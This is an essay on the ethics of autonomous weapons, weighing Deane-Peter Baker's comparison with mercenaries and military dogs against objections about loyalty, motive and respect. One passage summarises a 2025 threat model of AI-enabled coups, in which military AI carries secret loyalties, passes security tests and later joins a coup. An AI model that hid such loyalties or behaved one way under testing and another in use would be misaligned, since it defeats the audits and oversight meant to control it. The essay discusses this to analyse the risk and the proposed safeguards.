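# The mercenary analogy in the ethics of autonomous weapons

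## What the comparison claims

The mercenary analogy compares autonomous weapons to people who fight for pay. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human decision. Critics object that a machine has no loyalty to the side that deploys it, no proper motive for killing and no way to answer for what it does. People have long made much the same complaints about mercenaries. Deane-Peter Baker, a military ethicist at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, uses this resemblance to argue against banning the weapons. He reasons that if these faults do not make hiring mercenaries wrong in itself, they do not make using autonomous weapons wrong in itself either.

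Governments have not agreed on whether to ban or even restrict autonomous weapons. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a treaty among 128 states that limits particular kinds of arms. Its review conference in November 2026 agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", after Russia refused the word "negotiate" (Løvold 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). Nearly 100 countries had wanted talks on a binding ban (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Instead, a group of government experts will report back in 2028, and the rules it proposes could be binding or optional (Stanciuc 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*).

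### Weapons, mercenaries and contractors

There is a fair amount of agreement on what an autonomous weapon is. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) gives a short definition, covering systems that "select and engage targets without human intervention". According to Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026), the treaty's member states agreed on the basic elements of their own definition in September 2026. A weapon need not be sophisticated to meet the short definition, and a drone whose remote pilot picks the target and fires does not meet it, however advanced the drone is. According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), the drones now killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza are mostly of this semi-autonomous kind, with humans still remotely in control.

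"Mercenary" is much harder. The legal definition is in Article 47 of Additional Protocol I, a treaty of 1977 that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. A person counts as a mercenary only if every one of six conditions holds:

- someone has specially recruited the person, at home or abroad, to fight in an armed conflict;
- the person does in fact take a direct part in the hostilities;
- the person's motive is essentially private gain, and a party to the conflict, or someone acting for it, has promised material compensation well above what that party's own soldiers of similar rank and function receive;
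- the person is neither a national of a party to the conflict nor a resident of territory that a party controls;
- the person does not belong to the armed forces of a party to the conflict;
- no state outside the conflict has sent the person on official duty as a member of its own armed forces.

A person must meet all six criteria to be a mercenary in this sense, and a mercenary has no right to the status of a combatant or a prisoner of war. The definition covers few people. It excludes a guard who never joins the fighting and a well-paid foreigner who can show that the cause, not the money, was their main reason for going.

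The political philosopher Cécile Fabre finds the nationality test especially odd because it implies that an American who fought in Iraq for the US government as an employee of Blackwater, a private military company, was not a mercenary. *In Defence of Mercenarism* (Fabre 2010) therefore drops nationality, leaves motive open, and defines a mercenary as an individual who sells military expertise to a party in a conflict, outside the state's own recruitment and training, either directly or as the employee of a company. Fabre illustrates the definition with three soldiers. Blue enlists in the army of his home state, White takes a job with a private military company that holds government contracts, and Red works freelance and chooses his own wars. All three know that they will kill, or help others to kill, for pay. White and Red are mercenaries and Blue is not, and the only difference she sees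 is that Blue formally belongs to the state. Her definition is more useful for a comparison with weapons, because a definition that required a bad motive would settle in advance part of what the comparison is meant to test.

A private military contractor is a company that provides military or armed security services under contract, or one of its employees. Most of that work is not combat. Fabre lists specialised training, security details and logistics alongside the supply of combat troops, and cites a common estimate of about 20,000 private contractors in Iraq at the end of 2006, roughly three times the number of regular British soldiers there. Some contractors do fight, as the South African company Executive Outcomes did for the governments of Angola and Sierra Leone in the 1990s. The terms "contractor" and "mercenary" therefore overlap but are not synonyms, and much of the dispute over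 "mercenary" is about which contractors count as mercenaries. Baker avoids the dispute by writing of "contracted combatants", a phrase he chose because it is neutral.

Just war theory divides the ethics of war into *jus ad bellum*, which covers when people may go to war, and *jus in bello*, which covers how they may fight, including whom they may attack. In Fabre's outline, a belligerent needs a just cause and must ensure, as far as possible, that the war does no more harm than good. Individual soldiers must also observe proportionality (an attack must not do harm out of scale with its aim), necessity (no more force than the aim requires) and the immunity of non-combatants. Phillips (2021) points out in *The Automation of Authority* that writers on autonomous weapons have mostly worried about conduct, and less about whether a machine could properly open hostilities. The traditional complaints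 against mercenaries fit awkwardly into this scheme, because a soldier who hits only lawful targets, with no more force than necessary, might still be disloyal or greedy.

### Boxcutters and iron maidens

Baker wrote about military contractors before he wrote about autonomous weapons. His book *Just Warriors, Inc.* (2011) examined objections to hired fighters that go back to Machiavelli, about their reliability, political ambitions and motives. The title plays on two meanings of "just". Contractors are merely warriors, and whether they are also morally just depends on the same things as it does for national soldiers.

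In *when morally engaged are they*, Baker (2011) compares mercenaries to boxcutters. The UN Human Rights Council had passed a resolution on the use of mercenaries as a means of violating human rights and impeding the self-determination of peoples. Baker imagines that the Council had instead condemned the use of boxcutters as a means of hijacking airliners and crashing them into buildings. Anyone would support the aim, but a resolution that then dwelt on the evils of boxcutters would have missed the point. The actual resolution went further, declaring mercenaries a threat whatever their use or form. Baker thinks such a claim could make sense only if mercenaries resembled an iron maiden, a device whose sole purpose is torture.

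Baker then looks for a feature that would make them so and finds none. It cannot be pay, because regular soldiers are paid too, or combat, since most of the people the Council had in mind never fight. No single fault seems to unite the Flying Tigers, American airmen under contract to China who fought Japan in the Second World War, with Bob Denard, the French soldier of fortune who tried four times to overthrow the government of the Comoros. Baker adds that national armies have carried out far more atrocities and coups than contractors have. That is a weak point as it stands, because national armies are also far larger, so we learn little from the totals about which kind of force is more dangerous to employ. His better argument is that a contractor employed by a state acts for that state, exactly as its soldiers do, so it is hard to draw a moral line between the two. Mercenaries as a category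 are therefore like boxcutters, in that what matters is who uses them and for what purpose.

One reader, in a comment printed below the essay, found it troubling that Baker had likened people to tools. The complaint is fair, because mercenaries, unlike boxcutters, choose whom to serve and whether to obey. It would not apply if the argument were extended to autonomous weapons, which the 2011 essay does not discuss, because those weapons are tools.

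Weapons, unlike boxcutters, are made to kill. That alone does not make a weapon like an iron maiden, since just war theory permits some killing but no torture. But the law treats some weapons as objectionable whoever holds them. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has five protocols on particular weapons, and one of them bans lasers designed to blind people permanently, however just the cause. A weapon therefore cannot be judged only by who uses it and for what. Baker also has to show that autonomous weapons lack the kind of built-in fault that justified that ban.

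### Robots and dogs

From 2017 to 2019 Baker sat on the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, a research network that advised national delegations to the UN talks. He told UNSW that the book that grew out of this work responds to two main kinds of argument for a ban. The first is about consequences, for instance that the weapons will use force indiscriminately or disproportionately. The second is that letting a machine choose to kill a human being is wrong whatever the consequences.

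The comparison with mercenaries first appeared in *The Robot Dogs of War*, a chapter of an Oxford volume on lethal autonomous weapons. Baker (2021) argues there that some of the most common ethical objections to these weapons are overstated, misguided, or dependent on outside circumstances. In a short book, *Should We Ban Killer Robots?*, Baker (2022) considers trust and reliability, control and accountability, and motives and dignity, and concludes that the challenges are significant but do not justify a ban, even taken together.

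*Should We Ban Killer Robots?* compares autonomous weapons with mercenaries rather than with the killer robots of science fiction, which Baker considers the wrong kind of machine. The Terminator and HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, have minds that match or surpass ours, and the fear is that they will turn on their masters. Many autonomous weapons will run on fairly ordinary algorithms. This difference matters most for responsibility. If a machine were as intelligent as HAL, we would have to ask whether it should answer for what it did. Nearly everyone agrees that a merely autonomous weapon cannot answer for what it does, and critics fear that nobody else will. Baker also wrote in 2022 that AI was nowhere near human-level generality. That judgement looks dated now, but his distinction does not depend on it, because a weapon can select its own targets without general intelligence.

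Instead of the films, he proposes animals, which armies have long used as weapons. Medieval knights rode horses that had learned to bite and kick. During the Second World War, the psychologist B. F. Skinner trained pigeons to steer a glide bomb. A bird inside the bomb watched an image of an enemy ship on a small screen and pecked at the controls whenever the image drifted from the centre. The US military cancelled the project, largely because electronic guidance had improved.

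The most important animal in Baker's comparison is the combat assault dog, which works with special forces. It wears a camera, enters buildings ahead of the soldiers and attacks anyone it finds who is armed. This comes very close to the definition of an autonomous weapon, because once the handler sends the dog in, the dog chooses whom to attack. The soldiers usually do the killing, and Baker suggests thinking of the dog as one part of a lethal combat system. But he also cites an unconfirmed newspaper report that a dog with a British patrol in Syria killed a gunman by itself in 2018.

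"Dogs of war" is an old insult for mercenaries. Baker left it out of *Just Warriors, Inc.* because he could find no ethical problem behind it, but he later decided that the phrase fitted better than he had realised. A mercenary is a person, who can understand and refuse an order and whom a court can punish. Many objections to autonomous weapons start from the fact that none of this is true of a machine, and for those objections a dog is a closer match to the weapon than a mercenary is.

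### The parity argument

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a parity argument: if two cases share a feature, and that feature does not make one of them wrong, it does not make the other wrong either. The argument about autonomous weapons has three steps.

1. An objection to autonomous weapons rests on a feature that mercenaries or military dogs also have.
2. That feature does not make it wrong in itself to use mercenaries or dogs in war.
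3. So that feature does not make it wrong in itself to use autonomous weapons.

The argument only removes objections, one at a time, and gives no positive reason to build the weapons. It also cannot remove an objection that does not apply to mercenaries or dogs. For example, Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, told NPR that autonomous weapons are likely to proliferate because individuals and criminal groups can easily buy or even make them. Trained dogs and experienced soldiers both take a long time to produce, so comparing the weapons to either does little to address her concern.

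For dogs, there is very little support for the claim that the shared features are harmless in the familiar cases. Baker knows of no published objection to using dogs in war apart from concern for their own welfare. But the lack of other objections may only mean that nobody has had much reason to object, because armies use few dogs and keep them close to their handlers.

Baker and Fabre both offer substantial arguments that mercenary work can be permissible, though Fabre writes only about people and companies. She starts from the freedom to choose one's occupation but finds it insufficient, because a state does not earn a living, so this freedom cannot explain its right to hire. She then appeals to the defence of others. If a doctor may sell treatment to people who would die without it, a private soldier may sell protection to people whom a genocidal ruler is trying to kill. The appeal to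 occupation cannot apply to a weapon, but the appeal to defence perhaps can, since people under attack have an interest in whatever will lawfully protect them. However, Fabre defends hired soldiering only under strict conditions, and she says current practice does not meet them. Someone who applied her whole position to autonomous weapons could hold that they are not wrong in themselves and still oppose every present use of them.

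A critic can resist the comparison in two ways. The first is to deny the likeness. The mercenary and the machine may both lack loyalty, but the mercenary is capable of it, and he could still change his mind if he saw a child in the line of fire. Neither the military dog nor the machine can reason about right and wrong, but the dog works within reach of a handler, and soldiers usually do the killing. The critic has to name a difference and show that it matters morally for each objection separately.

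The other way is to accept the likeness and condemn both mercenaries and autonomous weapons. Anyone who agrees with the Human Rights Council that mercenaries are a threat in every form will not find it reassuring that autonomous weapons resemble them. Fabre rejects the moral condemnation of marketised war but describes it as the prevalent view.

The phrase "even when considered together" raises a further problem. Suppose that a weapon lacks a proper motive, like the mercenary, and cannot answer for its acts, like the dog. Each comparison may then answer one objection. But the mercenary can answer for what he does, and the dog may be devoted to its handler, so neither is an acceptable case with all the alleged faults at once. Faults that are tolerable separately can be intolerable together. For example, we let inexperienced people drive, and we let people drive at night in fog, but we might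 well forbid inexperienced people to drive at night in fog. Baker therefore needs more than separate comparisons to reach a conclusion about the combined case.

### Likeness as an accusation

A critic of autonomous weapons can use the same comparison, starting from the judgement that something is wrong with mercenaries and concluding that the same thing is wrong with the weapons. Baker and such a critic could agree completely about how alike the two are. They would disagree about mercenaries, and further facts about the weapons would not settle that disagreement.

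Laura A. Dickinson, a legal scholar, comes close to the critical use of the analogy but does not quite make it. Her *Drones, Automated Weapons, and Private Military Contractors* treats the turn to more autonomous weapons and the privatisation of military work as concurrent trends. She argues that both fragment decisions about the use of force and make it harder to hold anyone to account for breaches of the law of war, and that each adds to the other's effect. Her argument does not require contractors and machines to be alike in character. It also covers a situation that the parity argument leaves out, in which a state uses both at once and a contractor operates the autonomous weapon.

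## Loyalty and trust

Niccolò Machiavelli made the best-known case against mercenaries in *The Prince*, written around 1513. Chapter 12 describes them as disunited, undisciplined and faithless, brave among friends and cowardly in front of the enemy. He says they stay in the field only for a little pay, which is not enough to make them willing to die for an employer. He also complains that Italy's mercenary companies had made war safe for themselves by taking each other prisoner instead of killing.

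Machiavelli thought capable mercenary captains were even more dangerous, because they pursue their own greatness, at their employer's expense if necessary. His example is Francesco Sforza, whom Milan hired to fight Venice. Sforza beat the Venetians in 1448, then allied with them and made himself ruler of Milan.

Baker answered both charges in his master's thesis, *Private Military Companies and Civil-Military Relations Theory*, and repeated the answers almost word for word when he wrote about autonomous weapons. He doubts the first charge, that mercenaries lack the will to kill, and says that it would not be a moral failing if they did. A soldier who cannot do what battle requires is feeble or hopeless, which makes him bad at the job but not wicked. Some reluctance may even be a virtue, since a mercenary is less likely than a zealot to want the enemy's total destruction.

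This reply deals with squeamishness better than with desertion. A guard who takes a town's money and leaves when the attack comes has broken a promise to people who were depending on him, and we blame people for that. Whether mercenaries usually do this is a separate question. According to NDU Press (2019), the publisher of the US National Defense University, 500 mercenaries from Russia's Wagner Group attacked a gas plant in Syria with tanks and artillery. About 30 American commandos inside were in danger of being overrun and had to call in warplanes. Sean McFate (2017), who writes on private armies, told an Oxford seminar that Machiavelli's charge of faithlessness was "overwrought" and partly sour grapes. One battle and one lecture are not enough to establish how often mercenaries desert, but they are evidence against the idea that mercenaries always will.

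Baker responds to the charge that mercenaries may be tempted to seize power by arguing that national armies are at least as tempted, and that foreigners may have less reason to want to rule the country that hired them. Fabre notes that states at the mercy of their own soldiers or of rebels may gain control by hiring outsiders, and cites the common view that Sierra Leone could end its civil war only after it brought in Executive Outcomes.

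Machiavelli anticipated the objection that any armed man, mercenary or not, will behave the same way. He answered that a prince should command in person, and that a republic should send its own citizens as commanders, recall the bad ones and restrain the good ones by law. His complaint about mercenaries therefore depends on how firmly a government can control its commanders, and a government might control a hired commander firmly or a national one loosely.

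### Trust and reliance

Philosophers often distinguish trusting someone, who can then betray us, from merely relying on something, which can only fail. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier gives the example of Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If Kant had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were relying on his habits rather than his goodwill towards them.

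We can both trust and rely on soldiers and mercenaries, but we can only rely on an autonomous weapon. It lacks loyalty in the way a bridge does, which is not a fault. Critics who object that a machine has no loyalty therefore need to argue either that it is unreliable or that the people who build, supply and control it do not deserve trust.

*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that no single score can express a weapon's reliability, because reliability also depends on where the weapon is used and who uses it. A rifle jams more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest, and less often if a trained marine keeps clearing out the sand. An anti-radiation missile generally homes in on the strongest radio source it can find and cannot distinguish a military transmitter from a civilian one. If someone fires it where both are operating and it hits the civilian one, the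 missile has behaved as expected from its design, and the fault lies with whoever fired it there.

The same article points out that a system can be reliable even if nobody can see how it reaches its decisions, and gives combat assault dogs as an example. This supports Baker, who uses the same example. But a handler learns what a dog will do by living and training with it, and the dog's behavior does not change completely overnight. A software update can change how every weapon of a given type behaves, so earlier experience with the weapon may no longer be a good guide to what it will do.

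### Holding a bridge

Suppose a company is retreating across a bridge and needs someone to hold the far end for an hour. The enemy is about to overrun the position.

A terrified regular soldier may stay at his post because his comrades are there and his army can punish him if he runs. The political theorist Chiara Cordelli (2023) notes in *The wrong of mercenarism* that under US military law, a soldier who disobeys an order because it demands self-sacrifice can be punished, even by execution. A mercenary may stay for many of the same reasons. Baker points out that soldiers tend to fight for the others in their unit more than for any broad ideal, and that private units can have this cohesion too. But a mercenary who leaves has usually only broken a contract.

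An autonomous gun cannot become afraid or want to go home, so it will keep firing until the enemy destroys it, it runs out of ammunition, it malfunctions or someone else takes control of it.

Desertion, malfunction and capture by hacking would each lose the company the bridge when it is too late to send a replacement, so a commander has to plan for all three. But they are quite different morally. The deserter chose to leave and may have wronged the people behind him, although he also saved his own life, which mattered. Better pay, the threat of punishment or loyalty to friends might have changed his mind. None of these affects a blocked sensor, and a malfunction wrongs nobody unless someone was careless in building, testing or deploying the gun.

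When a gun is hacked, the enemy makes the hostile choice, and the gun may be working perfectly while it fires on the company it was supposed to protect. The nearest human equivalent is a garrison that changes sides. But an enemy has to win over the members of a garrison, whereas one flaw in shared software could give the enemy control of every gun of the same model. *The Prince* offers another parallel in its next chapter, on troops borrowed from a foreign ruler. Machiavelli considered them more dangerous than mercenaries, because they are united and already obey someone else.

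Loyalty matters in a human defender partly because it keeps him at his post when it is in his interest to run. The gun has no self-interest, so it does not need loyalty for that purpose. This is a stronger defence of the weapon than Baker's parity argument, which claims only that the weapon is no worse than the mercenary. But loyalty also makes people refuse bribes, and the gun's only substitute for that is good security.

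### Can anyone sell the right to decide whether to die?

Cordelli thinks there is something wrong with hiring mercenaries even if they are brave, well behaved and fighting for a just cause. Her argument uses Fabre's definition of a mercenary.

1. A contract is an enforceable promise, and a promise hands over the authority to decide something. If Ann promises to buy Ben a book, Ben now has the right to decide whether she buys it.
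2. Some authority is not ours to hand over. A promise to become a slave binds nobody, because it would give away the control over one's own life that makes the power to promise worth having.
3. Combat requires people who will stay when death becomes likely. If the mercenary's contract works like a soldier's enlistment, it tries to transfer the right to decide whether to sacrifice one's life.
4. A private promise cannot transfer that right. A mercenary who refuses to die therefore does the state no wrong.
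5. The contract could instead let the mercenary leave when the danger becomes too great. That promise would be valid, but a state able to raise its own army should generally not accept it, because it owes its citizens protection that does not depend on the goodwill of their defenders.
6. In both cases the state has no business holding the mercenary to the job. If it tries to, it subjects the mercenary to its arbitrary will.
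7. The mercenary's permission to use force for the state came only with the duty to fight, much as someone who agrees to water a neighbour's garden gains permission to enter it. If the duty fails, so does the permission, and the people whom the mercenary attacks are subject to an arbitrary will as well.

She calls the result "double domination". The argument does not condemn dangerous work in general. Loggers accept a risk of death, but a logger who runs from a falling tree does not wrong the employer.

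Fabre argues that if a company may sell guns to people who need them for a just defence, even though this contributes to killing, then a private soldier may sell his services for the same purpose. Cordelli replies that the manufacturer sells only a right over an object, while the soldier also gives others authority over his own life. Some terms on which a person may sell a car would be impermissible if he applied them to himself.

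Regular soldiers seem to make the same forbidden bargain as mercenaries, giving up by contract the right to decide whether to risk death. Cordelli replies that soldiers instead take up an office within a chain of command. While they act in that office, the state acts through them, and their private right to make that decision is suspended. Mercenaries stay outside the chain of command and only provide it with a service. A government could bring them inside, but she thinks it would then lose the savings and flexibility that made hiring them attractive.

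This is the weakest part of the argument. A soldier who takes an office still has plans and a life to lose, and those were the reasons the right could not be sold. Cordelli compares the change to becoming a footballer, who gains permission to tackle opponents, or a lawyer, who may gain some permission to mislead. These examples show that roles can change what people may do to others, but not that a role can suspend a right the person was unable to give away. Ned Dobos, a philosopher she discusses, avoids the problem by holding that the need for security can justify binding both soldiers and mercenaries. Cordelli rejects this because slavery contracts would remain void however useful they were.

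She does not apply her conclusion to very weak states, which may be unable to maintain an army, or to jobs in which the state can easily replace anyone who leaves. She also excludes combat tasks, such as operating drones, that carry little or no risk of death to the person doing them.

### A fighter with no life to risk

Cordelli does not discuss autonomous weapons, so applying her argument to them is an inference. Most of it seems not to apply. A machine makes no promise and has no right to life to give up. A government that buys one acquires a right over an object, like Fabre's customer at the arms manufacturer, which Cordelli accepts. Her exemption for drone operators also suggests that her argument does not extend to these weapons. If no promise has failed, her reason for saying that the people under attack are dominated no longer applies either.

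Cordelli's argument that hiring mercenaries for ground combat is usually wrong depends on a way in which mercenaries differ from autonomous weapons. Someone could therefore agree with her about mercenaries without objecting to the weapons on the same grounds, and a critic who wants to condemn the weapons for resembling mercenaries cannot use her argument.

Two of her premises may still count against autonomous weapons. She says that citizens' security should not depend on the goodwill of those who provide it. A machine has no will, but the company that maintains its software does. A state whose weapons stop working when that company withdraws support has much the same problem as a state whose mercenaries can leave. She also counts an agent's act as the state's own only if the state guides and controls how the agent carries it out. If nobody guides the choice of target after activation, it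 is less clear that the state has decided on that particular killing, even if the weapon is seen as an extension of the state.

### Soldiers who refuse

So far the worry has been that a fighter might not obey. A machine that obeys whoever controls it raises the opposite worry, because governments and would-be dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse. Even Cordelli, who holds that soldiers must be ready to die, gives them the right to refuse to die for an evidently unjust cause.

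Refusals to obey orders have sometimes affected who governs. In August 1991 members of Alpha, a KGB special unit, declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but his superiors removed him and sent in the army anyway. Refusal works as a check only if enough people refuse or if those who refuse are hard to replace.

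Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove the need for this cooperation. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. Developers could build secret loyalties into AI systems, such as military robots that pass security tests and later take part in a coup. A small group could also keep the most capable systems for itself and use them for planning, weapons development and cyberattacks. These scenarios are hypothetical, and replacing an army takes far more than a weapon that can pick a target. But the armed machines would need obedience rather than human-level intelligence, so Baker's point that many autonomous weapons will run on ordinary algorithms does not answer the concern.

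An employer could seize power using autonomous weapons, which cannot refuse orders. Baker's reply to Machiavelli does not address this danger. Machiavelli feared that a mercenary captain would seize power from his employer, and Baker is right that national officers are tempted too. But mercenaries can refuse to fight, and Fabre even thinks that a freelance soldier is better placed than a regular one to avoid an unjust war, since he has more control over where he fights.

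The republican preference for citizen armies reflects an older version of the concern. Cordelli recalls Rousseau's fear that citizens who hired others to fight would come to value comfort more than freedom. Fabre reports Kant's objection that hiring men to kill uses them as "mere machines" in the hands of the state. Kant also wanted to abolish standing armies, with an exception only for citizens who take up arms occasionally. These concerns carry over fairly easily to autonomous weapons. A ruler who needs citizens to fight has to keep some of them willing, but one with money can hire strangers instead, and one with enough autonomous weapons may need very few people at all.

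Obedient machines could also prevent some coups. A general who wants to overthrow an elected government needs troops who will follow him, and weapons that accept commands only from the lawful authorities would be useless to him. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend rules against using AI systems to help with a coup, audits for hidden loyalties, and buying critical systems from several independent suppliers. These measures address who controls the weapons and how many they control. A warship's automatic missile defence is of little use for occupying a capital, so the risk of a coup is a better argument for such limits than for banning every autonomous weapon.

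Some human check on the use of autonomous weapons would remain. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* estimates that one working robotic rifleman would need at least a roboticist, a computer scientist and an armaments specialist, besides any crew to transport it, and any of them could refuse to work. But a technician who services a weapon may not know where it will be used days later, while a soldier at the scene can see who is there.

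## Motive and respect for the enemy

Many people object to a mercenary killing for money, even if he keeps his post and never turns on his employer. The objection comes from the just war tradition, which requires right intention, meaning that whoever wages war should intend to right the wrong that justifies it. Critics of mercenaries apply this rule to each fighter. As Fabre points out, "right intention" can refer to a person's aim or to their motive, and the complaint about mercenaries usually concerns motive. A man can help defend an invaded country, which is a just aim, and do it only for the salary.

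The complaint is that the mercenary has a bad motive, greed, and lacks a good one, such as concern for the people he is defending. These charges are separate, since someone who fights because he is bored at home is not greedy but still lacks a good motive. A machine also lacks a good motive, and it cannot be greedy because it cannot want money.

### Killing for money

The philosopher C. A. J. Coady opens his 2008 chapter *Morality and the Mercenary Warrior* with Machiavelli's remark that mercenaries do nothing but harm, and asks what is morally distinctive about them. Fabre, who counts Coady as a sceptic about hiring mercenaries, takes up one of his suggestions in discussing motive. If a mercenary does wrong by killing for gain, a government that hires him condones the wrong, but it may have no other way to stop an unjust invasion. Its leader then has "dirty hands", because hiring the mercenary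 is wrong but letting the invader win would be worse.

Tony Lynch and Adrian Walsh, philosophers at the University of New England in Australia, defended mercenaries against the motive objection in *The Good Mercenary* (2000). Fabre considers their rebuttal powerful, and her own follows the same lines. Lynch and Walsh also coined the word "lucrepath" for a person who would do anything for money and values it above all else. Baker (2011) agrees that such a person has gone badly wrong, but thinks that few of the people the UN Human Rights Council calls mercenaries are lucrepaths, and that lucrepaths are found in every walk of life. He adds that we honour soldiers, who are also paid.

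Baker gives no figures on how common lucrepaths are, and his point about pay shows only that taking money for fighting is not wrong in itself. Many soldiers would not serve without pay, which weakens the reply a critic could make that soldiers, unlike mercenaries, would serve anyway. Fabre notes that many young people enlist to escape poverty, to find an outlet for aggression or because they need a structured life, while some private soldiers are veterans who believe they are still defending their country.

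She then supposes for the sake of argument that mercenaries do fight for money and that this makes what they do wrong. She thinks they could still have a right to make the contract, because people have a right to do some things that are wrong. One of her examples is a man who became a surgeon because cutting into anaesthetised people arouses him. His motive is repellent, but it would justify stopping him only if it made him a worse surgeon. Likewise, a patient who needs an operation may hire a doctor who cares only about the fee, and a state under attack may hire soldiers who care only about their pay.

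Greed might make mercenaries worse soldiers if it made them more likely to commit atrocities. Fabre answers by listing crimes committed by regular armies that believed in their cause, including the Wehrmacht, the Red Army and the French army in Algeria. These examples at least show that believing in a cause is a poor safeguard against atrocities.

### A machine with no motive

An autonomous weapon cannot be a lucrepath, someone motivated only or mainly by money. The company that made it may be greedy, but a company that makes rifles may be greedy too. The only charge about motive that can apply to the weapon itself is that it lacks a good one.

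Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser developed that charge in 2015. Madock sets out their two arguments in *Robot warfare* (2024). The first is that nobody can write down moral judgement as a list of rules, and a machine can only follow rules. The second is that even a machine with a perfect list would not kill for the right reasons, because it would not act for reasons at all. On the accounts of action they favour, acting for a reason requires something like beliefs and desires, which a machine does not have.

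They support the second argument with two imaginary soldiers. Racist Soldier fights in a just war and obeys all its rules, but he kills because he hates the enemy's race. Sociopathic Soldier also obeys the rules, but he feels nothing when he kills people. The authors expect us to think it wrong to send either man, and they think sending an autonomous weapon is wrong for a similar reason.

The argument about rules is out of date because many AI systems now learn from examples instead of following written rules. This does not prove that they have moral judgement, but critics can no longer rule it out just by saying that judgement cannot be written as a list of rules. The argument about reasons does not depend on how the machine was built.

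Of the two soldiers, the sociopath is much more like the machine, which hates nobody. But some of our unease about him may come from doubting that he will keep obeying the rules, and in a weapon that would be a problem of reliability. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that some sociopaths will always get into armies unnoticed, but they oppose a policy of sending large numbers of them to fight. They also accept that their objection could be outweighed, for instance if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers do. Baker, who denies only that such objections justify a ban, could agree with much of this.

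Purves and Jenkins later acknowledged in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, written with Skerker, that their own objection "cuts both ways", because a machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers killed out of hatred, concern about motives would favour replacing them with machines.

A mercenary can have one reason for taking a job and another for firing a particular shot. He may have signed up for the money and still shoot a man because that man is firing on a village. An autonomous weapon has no reason for being there or for firing. So if Purves, Jenkins and Strawser are right, their objection counts against the weapon more than against most mercenaries, and Baker cannot answer it by pointing out that soldiers also work for pay.

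Madock thinks that the 2015 argument by Purves, Jenkins and Strawser implies that some permissible wars are wrong. He imagines two countries that settle a dispute by sending only autonomous weapons into an empty zone and agree to accept the result, like a duel between champions. He takes this war to be permissible because nobody dies, yet the argument implies that it is wrong because the weapons act for no reasons. But Purves, Jenkins and Strawser were objecting to machines that make decisions about life and death. No human life is at stake in Madock's duel, so they need not condemn it.

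### Does anyone choose the target?

In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2016) asks what we owe to the enemies we kill. He concedes more about the abilities of autonomous weapons than many critics do. He thinks they might tell military from civilian targets very reliably in the air or under the sea, where there are few civilians. He asks whether anything would still be wrong with using them there.

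Sparrow starts from Thomas Nagel's essay *War and Massacre* (1972). Nagel held that whatever we deliberately do to a person must be "aimed at him as a subject" and must express an attitude to him, not just to the situation. A soldier may therefore shoot an enemy soldier who is fighting him, but may not attack the man's family to make him give up. Sparrow concludes that even in war, an attacker must stand in some relation to the people he attacks. He must recognise what makes them legitimate targets, and so recognise that they might have had a right not to be attacked.

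When an autonomous weapon picks the target, that relation seems to be missing. The machine cannot recognise anyone as a person, and the commander never considered this particular target, so in a sense nobody has decided that the target should die. *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, an essay from the military affairs website The Strategy Bridge, makes a similar argument in Kantian terms: if it is wrong to treat people as mere means, it seems wrong to let a mere means decide how to treat them. The essay adds that a human may feel mercy and hold fire even when shooting would be permissible.

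Sparrow then raises an objection to his own argument, that the robot may be only the tool with which the commander kills. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away probably does not know who is there, and a landmine kills whoever happens to step on it. If the people who use these weapons can stand in the right relation to their victims, so can a commander who launches an autonomous weapon. Sparrow replies that the comparison might equally make us more uneasy about landmines. He also thinks that the more advocates praise a weapon for making complex decisions alone, the harder it is to believe that it merely carries out its commander's intention. But he accepts that some weapons now in development probably have no agency, and that his strongest argument works only if the robot itself does the killing.

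In an interview with *Ethics & International Affairs*, Sparrow said that the weapon "in some sense" determines who should live or die. He went further in a rejoinder to critics, which Skerker and colleagues quote, writing that the robot's agency would make it implausible to say that the person who launched it had killed anyone. *Robots and Respect Revisited* has since extended the subject from autonomous weapons to autonomous military operations. If machines ran a whole operation, the commander would be even further removed from choosing each target.

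### The mercenary's rifle

Sparrow's 2016 article does not discuss mercenaries. But if an autonomous weapon is only a tool, it resembles the mercenary's rifle more than the mercenary. We don't fault a rifle for lacking a proper motive, so we would ask instead about the motive of the person who launched the weapon. That person might be a lucrepath seeking a bonus or a conscientious officer using the same model to stop a massacre.

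If an autonomous weapon is only a tool, the motive objection fails because tools do not need motives. This would support Baker's conclusion, but it would make his comparison with mercenaries largely unnecessary, since the objection would fail even if mercenaries were as bad as Machiavelli thought. If the weapon is more than a tool, the comparison becomes relevant again, but so does a mercenary's ability to recognise his target as a person.

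The rifle is also an imperfect match, because a rifleman normally picks his own target. Sparrow defines an autonomous weapon as one that leaves some uncertainty about whom it will attack, and why, even when it works perfectly. Whoever launches it therefore knows less about the killing than a rifleman, and perhaps about as much as someone who lays a mine.

### Public revulsion

Sparrow has a second argument, which applies even if the weapon is only a tool. What counts as respect depends partly on shared conventions. Mutilating a dead enemy causes him no suffering, but it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses, and societies differ about what counts as mutilation. Sparrow believes most people already see sending a robot to kill someone as an expression of contempt for human life. If so, a commander who launches one does have a relation to the people it kills, and it is a disrespectful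 one. He thinks this is enough to justify a ban, although he admits people's revulsion may fade as they get used to the weapons.

Defenders of autonomous weapons often say that a missile does the same damage whether it comes from a robot or a piloted helicopter. Sparrow persuasively replies that if the robot is the commander's means of killing, we have to judge the robot as a means, and not only the missile it carries.

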